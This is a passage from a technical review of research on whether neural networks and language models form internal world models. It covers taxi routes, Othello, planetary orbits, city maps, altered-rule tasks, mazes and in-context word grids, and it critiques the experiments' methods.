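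The training sets differ in size as well as in the type of route, but size alone is an unlikely explanation. The network trained on noisy shortest paths has the same architecture as the large random-walk network and processed nearly twice as many tokens in training, counting repeats. The small random-walk network has about as many parameters in its layers as the shortest-paths network. But the random-walk set has three times as many distinct routes as the noisy set, so a cleaner experiment would train both networks on the same number of distinct routes.

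The type of route changes what a network has to learn. A shortest route usually leaves only one good move at each intersection, and a network can often find it from the direction of the destination and a few local habits. All of these networks track that direction reasonably well. On a random walk, any exit might come next, so accurate prediction requires knowing every exit at every intersection. Random and championship Othello games differ in the same way, and for both taxi routes and Othello, the network trained on random sequences did much better on the metrics.

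The two networks trained on shortest paths failed after almost any detour. Internal measurements are consistent with this behaviour, since most of the map is missing or unused.

### Predicting the next internal state

Changing the training objective might also improve the map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, start from the observation that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing in ordinary training forces it to keep a complete summary of the past at each step. They train a second, small network $g$ alongside the transformer. From the transformer's final activations $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, it predicts the next activations:

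$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

The transformer learns to make both the next token and its own next activations predictable. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, $h_t$ contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. After training, the transformer runs without the second network.

They trained small networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, where the original network had one. With ordinary training, 85% of routes with random detours were valid, and with the new objective 95% were. A simpler objective, predicting several future tokens at once, also reached 95%, but its compression score was 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the new objective. (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests another variant on the shortest-paths routes.)

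The advantage was smaller on the harder tests that Beckmann and colleagues ran on the same networks. Success with detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%, and the compression score from 0.523 to 0.556. The street map improved most clearly, with the probes' accuracy for the next intersection rising from 81.9% to 94.8%. This makes sense because predicting the next activations requires knowing where a move leads. But the small network with ordinary training did far better with detours than the large one (77.5% against 63.1%), possibly because it trained for longer. The type of route and the length of training seem to matter more than the new objective.

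### A map that the network can't always use

Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the preprint. Under their definition, a network recovers the world only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every legal route. The random-walk network doesn't meet this standard, and Beckmann and colleagues' findings don't change that. But a network with a perfect map would also fail if it lost track of its position once in a billion rides, so failing doesn't show whether a network lacks a map or tracks its position unreliably.

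In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also wanted to know whether training on directions could produce a map of a city that nobody had surveyed, and that practical question remains open. To compute the average activations for each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues had to know where the taxi was at every step, which requires the real map. Their method confirms that the network has learned the streets, but it wouldn't give a map to someone who didn't already have one.

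The preprint has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether the network's internal map is coherent. The false streets came from an algorithm that treats every illegal move as evidence of what the map contains. The position edits, the probes on withheld intersections and the repaired rides all suggest that most of those moves came from errors in the network's internal record of its position. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the random-walk network has a world model on ordinary rides, because a simple function can read the position from its activations and the position affects its moves. Their definition doesn't specify how far outside the training distribution this has to remain true.

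It therefore seems best to state which inputs a claim about a world model covers. The random-walk network has a world model of Manhattan that it uses reliably on rides like those in training, and less reliably on long rides far from the destination. Calling this "no world model" would group it with the networks trained on shortest paths, which need a different remedy. An experimenter could test this distinction by training the random-walk network further on long, distant rides in only the northern half of Manhattan, then testing it on similar rides in the southern half. If the network already represents the southern streets and only needs more training in tracking its position, it should improve there too.

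## Retraining on a new task that shares the same world

Experimenters can also retrain a network on a new task in the same world. Suppose they take a network that predicts Othello moves and briefly train it to predict which player has more discs. If the network already represents the board, it only has to learn to compare two counts, so it should need few examples. It should also make the same prediction for any two games that reach the same position.

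### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. It measures how a network extrapolates after fine-tuning on a small dataset. Despite its name, it doesn't read the network's activations.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after a sequence $x$, such as the Othello board after a series of moves. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and collected its predictions for other sequences. They did this 100 times with new labels. A board that is missing from the fine-tuning data has no correct answer, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. If $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

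$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB (respecting state) is high if sequences that reach the same board get the same label. D-IB (distinguishing state) is high if different boards often get different labels. A network that always predicted the label 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

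In ordinary Othello games, two sequences usually reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reorderings. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used all 210 legal orderings of ten moves that lead to a common board, along with every shorter sequence within those orderings.

They tested a transformer and four architectures that update a running summary after each move. In a separate test, they fine-tuned each network to predict which colour had more discs. The table compares networks with and without pretraining on Othello games.

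| Network | R-IB, untrained → pretrained | D-IB, untrained → pretrained | Accuracy on disc majority, untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

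All five pretrained networks choose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but Vafa and colleagues conclude from the probe that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. For the transformer, the most striking case, pretraining on 20 million games improved neither score. However, the last column is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because pretraining made the transformer far better at a question that depends on the colour of every disc.

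Vafa and colleagues also report that the probe is related to performance on new tasks. They combine its scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on three questions about the board. They give these correlations without signs, and recalculating them from the published scores shows that all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio, but the correlations stay negative without it. The ratio is not a good guide to how well a network will learn a new task.

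One reason may be that D-IB treats any two boards as unrelated, even if they differ by a single disc. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB. R-IB doesn't have this problem, since any function of the board alone would score 1. The transformer scored 0.70, so its predictions also depended on something else, perhaps the order of the moves. But a network can encode both the board and the order of the moves, and training on 100 random labels does little to make it use only one of them.

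### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the board, they may extrapolate from the list of legal moves, which is all they need for their original task. Vafa and colleagues tested this by calculating D-IB separately for different boards with different legal moves and different boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on the first group and 0.46 on the second, so it was more likely to treat different boards alike when their legal moves matched. The other four networks also scored lower on the second group.

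The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They infer that the network often recovers just "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

Both results have a simpler possible explanation. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs, so a network that confuses similar boards would show the same gap. This problem is easier to see in another of their experiments, in which a walker moves along a line of five places. The three middle places share the same legal moves, but they are also close together, at 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for all other pairs. One wrong disc also often leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a predicted board with a few random errors could pass the legal-moves test. Experimenters could control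 for these problems by comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of discs, and by adding random errors to correct boards.

A network can also group states by their legal moves and still have an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues found that 91% of the taxi network's intersection codes are closest to the average code for intersections with the same legal moves, yet the codes still identify individual intersections. After fine-tuning on a few examples, that network might well give similar answers for intersections in the same group, even though it can distinguish them.

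### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its one-step squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the probe has to compare degrees of similarity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the state. For each pair of inputs, they then measured how close the predictions were:

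$$I(x,x')=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(m_D(x)-m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

They compared these values with those of an oracle, a model that receives the true state. A network that extrapolated from the state would match the oracle, but this network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

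$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the time points, and the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, it predicted only the strength of the force. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search found five different formulas, such as $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and never Newton's law. When they applied the same search to a simple method that receives the true state and uses the two most similar training examples, it found the correct law all five times.

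Probably no simple formula fits the network's predictions, and the search returns a different poor fit for each sample. Vafa and colleagues interpret the result as the network behaving as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes too far, because all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle receives both masses in the formula. The network gets almost no information about the planet's mass from its path, since a light planet's orbit around a heavy star hardly depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two correct forces from each test system, but it still had to infer the missing factor from those two numbers.

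Missing masses can't explain all the failures, though. For the solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths around their common centre reveal the masses. The formula recovered from this network was $F\propto m_1/e^r$, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

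### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how positions are encoded. Each coordinate is one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors predicted the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of positions can't compute distances, let alone forces. But they probed only the input vectors, and the network could hardly predict positions as precisely as it does unless its later layers had a finer map.

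They then trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet per orbit and coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors quickly accumulated and sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity, so they added noise to the training inputs, which made the network more robust. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input. With two, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100, the probes recovered the ellipse with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

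This makes sense, because for a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The last term is the effect of gravity, so a network that sees only two positions has to compute something close to the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton explained the orbits. The networks with longer contexts also made more accurate predictions, so the original training task gives a network no reason to prefer forces.

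The ellipse also raises a problem for the inductive bias probe. If the star's mass is known, the planet's position and velocity follow from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. A network that encodes the ellipse can therefore have the full state in different coordinates. The probe's labels were linear functions of positions, velocities and masses, but they can be complicated functions of the ellipse. A network could fail the probe because it uses different coordinates, even if it has the full state.

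Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces, so it is unclear whether the network given two positions would pass the test that the original failed. Every star in their data also has the same mass, so the force depends only on position. If the stars had different masses, the network would need at least three positions, because two give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration.

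### Adding new cities to a map

Retraining can also add new places to test whether they join the existing map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks never see coordinates. Each city's name is a random number, and the networks learn from the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three cities form. The activations of a network trained on all seven kinds contained a recognisable world map.

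Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of one kind of question involving them. The data also included some of the original questions to prevent forgetting. If the network places the new cities on its map, it should be able to answer the other six kinds of question about them.

Fine-tuning on angles improved answers about Atlantis on all the other tasks, while fine-tuning on distances improved only the distance answers. When Park fine-tuned on two kinds of question at once, pairs that included distance often gave worse results than the better of the two kinds alone.

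A linear probe of the network's map, fitted on 4,000 ordinary cities, was used to locate Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when the data did not. A network trained with Atlantis from the beginning located it as accurately as any other city, so the region itself is not the cause. Doubling the network's width didn't solve the problem.

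This was a fair test, because distances to three known cities that do not lie on a line are enough to fix a location, and the network already had a good map. Fine-tuning on distances bypassed that shared map, so an experimenter who used only that task could easily have concluded that the network had none. Park does not explain why distances have this effect, though networks trained only on distances also had the most unusual representations.

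### Overwriting a representation

Retraining can also change the representation it is supposed to test. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 networks on a version of the same cities and tasks, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, finding the angle between two line segments that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle, which a random guess would achieve about 6% of the time.

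The networks had almost the same pretraining error, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. On new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median network was 89% accurate, so most had learned the task without learning to apply it across the two groups.

Yang and Park tested whether the internal map was responsible. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout training raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Training two poor networks to match the activations of one of the best raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while training them to match its outputs left them at about 7%. Differences in the map therefore explain at least part of the variation.

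The weights of networks that generalised badly also tended to change more during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the activations that carry the map, many of these networks could no longer learn the new task even within one group. Within-group accuracy now ranged from 10% to 86% and correlated more strongly with accuracy on mixed questions (0.67, up from 0.51). Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently let these networks fit the task by reshaping their maps, so the penalty makes retraining a better test of what a network had already learned.

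But retraining doesn't always repair a poor map. Yang and Park pretrained some networks without any questions linking the Americas to the rest of the world, and these networks learned two separate maps. Fine-tuning on questions that linked the two regions did not merge the maps, and accuracy on angle questions that mixed the regions stayed at about 11%.

A fairer retraining test for Othello-GPT would start with several networks trained from different random weights. Experimenters could fine-tune each to predict which player has more discs, training on one move order for each board and testing on another that reaches the same board. They would penalise changes to the activations and use a frozen probe to check that the board was still encoded the same way. An untrained network would provide a lower reference point, and a network given the true board an upper one. The same controls would help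 when retraining a small-board network on a few games from a larger board, because fine-tuning might build a new representation instead of extending the old one.

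## General-purpose language models, whose training data are unknown

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what their networks had trained on, so they could say which examples were new. But developers of the language models behind chatbots train them on enormous collections of text and usually keep the details private, so outsiders can rarely show that a test lies outside the training distribution.

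Not knowing the training data makes both success and failure harder to interpret. A model that adds correctly in base 9 might have a general procedure for addition, or its training data might have included many base-9 sums. A model that fails might lack the procedure, or the prompt might use an unfamiliar format. The weights of many leading models are also private, so outside researchers can't settle the question by probing or editing the activations.

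### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

The usual substitute for an out-of-distribution test is to change one rule of a task that the model does well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* for 11 tasks with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the set of conditions, such as the number base. They vary $w$ rather than $x$, which is what an ordinary test varies. If the original and changed tasks are equally difficult, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both.

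The prompt includes the new rule, so the model has enough information to work out the answer. To check that the model understood the rule, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table shows some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step.

| Task | Change | Ordinary version | Altered version | Easier question |
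|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
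| Giving the coordinates of objects | East and west swapped | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly but could hardly use them. With the pieces swapped, for example, White can't begin by moving a knight to f3, because neither knight can reach that square. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so a score of 53.6% is not clearly better than guessing. (The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained coped far better with shuffled pieces, but it receives the board as input.)

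Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the familiar version. They also found signs that exposure during training affects performance. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped than with the normal directions (95% versus 84%), possibly because some plotting software uses a vertical axis that points down. They acknowledge that nobody can know how often a particular altered rule appeared in a model's training data, so the real gap might be larger than measured.

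The gap could also be smaller than it looks. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Sixteen examples are far too few to cover the possible sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed, and much of its original failure was in not applying it. Wu and colleagues emphasise, however, that a gap remained in most bases.

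Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a model can sometimes convert an altered task back into the familiar one. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into three steps: convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the sum back. To add 57 and 14 in base 8, a model could compute $47+12=59$ and write the answer as 73. This method is valid, but it doesn't require an addition procedure that works in every base. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer have plenty of room for such conversions.

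No one appears to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on 2026 models. The nearest recent result comes from *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which tested six models. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The questions are open-ended and require models to work out long chains of consequences, so the scores are not comparable with those from a test of whether an opening is legal. They also don't show whether current models still fail when a familiar task has one new rule.

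The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. Its scores measure behaviour, not what a model represents internally.

### The same maze in two formats

Another approach keeps the task the same and changes only how the prompt presents it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on mazes from 5×5 to 9×9, with 50 of each size. The prompt either listed every pair of connected cells or drew the maze as rows of characters, with symbols for walls and open squares. The table shows the percentage of correct paths when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with results for lists before the slash and for drawings after it.

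| Model | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 80 / 16 | 52 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30 / 32 | 28 / 28 | 24 / 16 | 14 / 18 | 8 / 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 / 26 | 74 / 34 | 60 / 8 | 26 / 14 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 / 30 | 68 / 26 | 40 / 14 | 28 / 14 | 24 / 10 |

Accuracy fell as the mazes grew, and three of the four models did much better with lists. Removing the request for step-by-step reasoning from the prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy on 5×5 lists to 8% and Claude's to zero. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format and have no robust spatial world model. The first three models in the table are smaller, faster versions from 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

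On 5×5 mazes, the scores for drawings range only from 26% to 34%, while the scores for lists range from 30% to 86%. This suggests that something about the drawings held all four models back, possibly the coordinates. A drawing made only of walls and open squares needs extra rows and columns to show which neighbouring cells connect, so a 5×5 maze takes up at least 9×9 characters. A model could find the right route through the drawing and still give the wrong coordinates.

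The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of size. An answer counted as correct only if it matched one stored path, but the mazes contain loops, so a maze can have several valid routes, some of them equally short. Such ties are more likely in larger mazes.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size and tested it on others. This experiment is closer to the board-size tests because it controls which sizes appear in fine-tuning. After training on 5×5 mazes, accuracy was 80.6% on new 5×5 mazes, 40.7% on 6×6 and 9.3% on 9×9. A copy trained on 9×9 mazes solved 53.7% of 9×9 mazes and 77.8% of 5×5 mazes. Part of the drop from 80.6% to 9.3% therefore reflects the difficulty of large mazes, and the rest probably comes from the change of size. The results also suggest that transfer to smaller mazes is much easier than transfer to larger ones.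 The tests of the four chat models had no such control, so their decline with size could be due to difficulty alone.

### Follow-up questions about one maze

To test whether models build a map of a maze and reuse it, Li, Zhu and colleagues asked four questions in a row about which of two points in a maze was closer to a third, the last repeating the first. They summarise the result as models treating each question independently, but their detailed findings are more mixed.

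Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote out nearly the same reasoning twice. Claude often mentioned its "previous analysis" and reused the distances, while DeepSeek gave a short answer the second time. Repeating the reasoning is also weak evidence that a model lacks a map. The earlier answer is still in the prompt, so the model could be copying it, and recalculating from the original maze is a sensible way to avoid errors.

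In another test, the models compared distances between the four corners and the centre. The researchers expected the first two answers to help with the third, but three of the models showed no sign of reusing earlier results. However, the three questions involve six distances, none of which appears twice. A search outward from the centre could provide information for several questions, but a model that worked out only the distances it needed would have had nothing to reuse.

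### Maps built from local descriptions

Some researchers look for a map in a model's activations. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can combine separate statements about how places relate to each other. They report in a May 2025 preprint that the models inferred relations that no description had stated and planned routes between places that were not directly connected. They also report that the activations encoded coordinates matching the real layout and tracked the current position along a route. The models they tested date from May 2025 or earlier.

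Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, describe a different internal organisation. They found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, even between things with invented names, which the models can't have learned about in training. But the models mostly stored the relations as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it. They did not place everything in a single coordinate system beforehand. Editing the stored links changed the models' answers in predictable ways, so the models were using those links.

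These results can both be true. A probe might assemble approximate coordinates from many links, much as it could roughly locate a city from its country alone. One test would compare pairs of places that are equally far apart but separated by different numbers of stated links. The model's errors should increase with the number of links if it combines them when asked, but the number should matter much less if it reads both positions from a map.

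Researchers studying a closed model can only ask it for its map of a space. *Theory of Space* (2026) has a model explore a space and write down where everything is, then compares this written map with the true layout and with what the model has just observed. These comparisons can reveal contradictions that a single question would miss. But a model might work out the map only when asked to write it, so an accurate written map doesn't show that the model used one for its other answers.

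### Representations formed in context

Even when a model's training data are unknown, researchers can give it a prompt with new contents. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words at random to the squares of a grid. Sixteen words can fill a 4×4 grid in about 21 trillion ways, so a model has almost certainly never seen the same arrangement. The prompt contains a random walk on the grid, written as a list of the words it passes through. The model has to infer from the list which words are neighbours.

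As the walk gets longer, neighbouring words come to have similar activations. Lepori and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which in its normalised form is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours are closer together than other pairs.

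They then tested whether the models could use this structure. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as each word and the one two squares below it, and the model had to supply the partner of a new word. OLMo 2 and three sizes of Gemma 3 all did poorly. On the 4×4 grid they were right about 40% of the time, but guessing can come close to that. With the two-step rule, the 16 words form eight separate pairs. The prompt shows six of these pairs and one word from a seventh, which leaves three words, so a model that picked one of the three at random would be right a third of the time.

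Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The models' activations also reflected the grid less clearly in the example pairs than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the representation largely inert, meaning that researchers can read it but it plays little or no part in the answer.

The researchers ran the same test on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that generate written reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. The researchers could not tell whether the models had failed to encode the grid or had encoded it without using it, because they had no access to the models' activations.

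In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that a better prompt can overcome part of this problem. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The words were in different places each time, so a model could not copy the arrangement. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested.

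Probes trained separately for each number of demonstrations were about equally accurate, so the demonstrations did not make the grid easier to read from the activations. But a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, so the representation had moved to different directions in the activations. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations made the models rely more on the grid. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts, such as eliminating words already used, also contributed to the improvement.

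In the small-model taxi and Othello experiments, whether a network used its representation seemed to depend mainly on its training and on the sequence it was following. Here the weights and the final question stayed the same, but changing the earlier part of the prompt changed how much the model used the representation. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a language model has no usable world model.

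Matsutani and colleagues also gave language models Othello games of 8 to 52 moves as text. Demonstrations from other games made the models more likely to choose a legal next move. But a random empty square would be legal 41% of the time, compared with 16% for a random square on the whole board, so some of the gain could come from learning to avoid occupied squares. Matsutani and colleagues analysed representations only for the word grids, so the Othello result doesn't show that the models kept track of the discs.

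Random words also solve only part of the problem of unknown training data. The arrangement is new, but the models have probably read many descriptions of grids and puzzles about them, so these experiments can't show whether a model learned to infer a grid from a general procedure or from many similar examples. OLMo 2 could help because its developers have published its training data. Researchers could count how often each altered rule or type of puzzle appears in that text, then check whether accuracy rises with the counts. They could also train a new copy without the closest examples, just as the arithmetic experiments left out a square of sums, although this would take far more compute.
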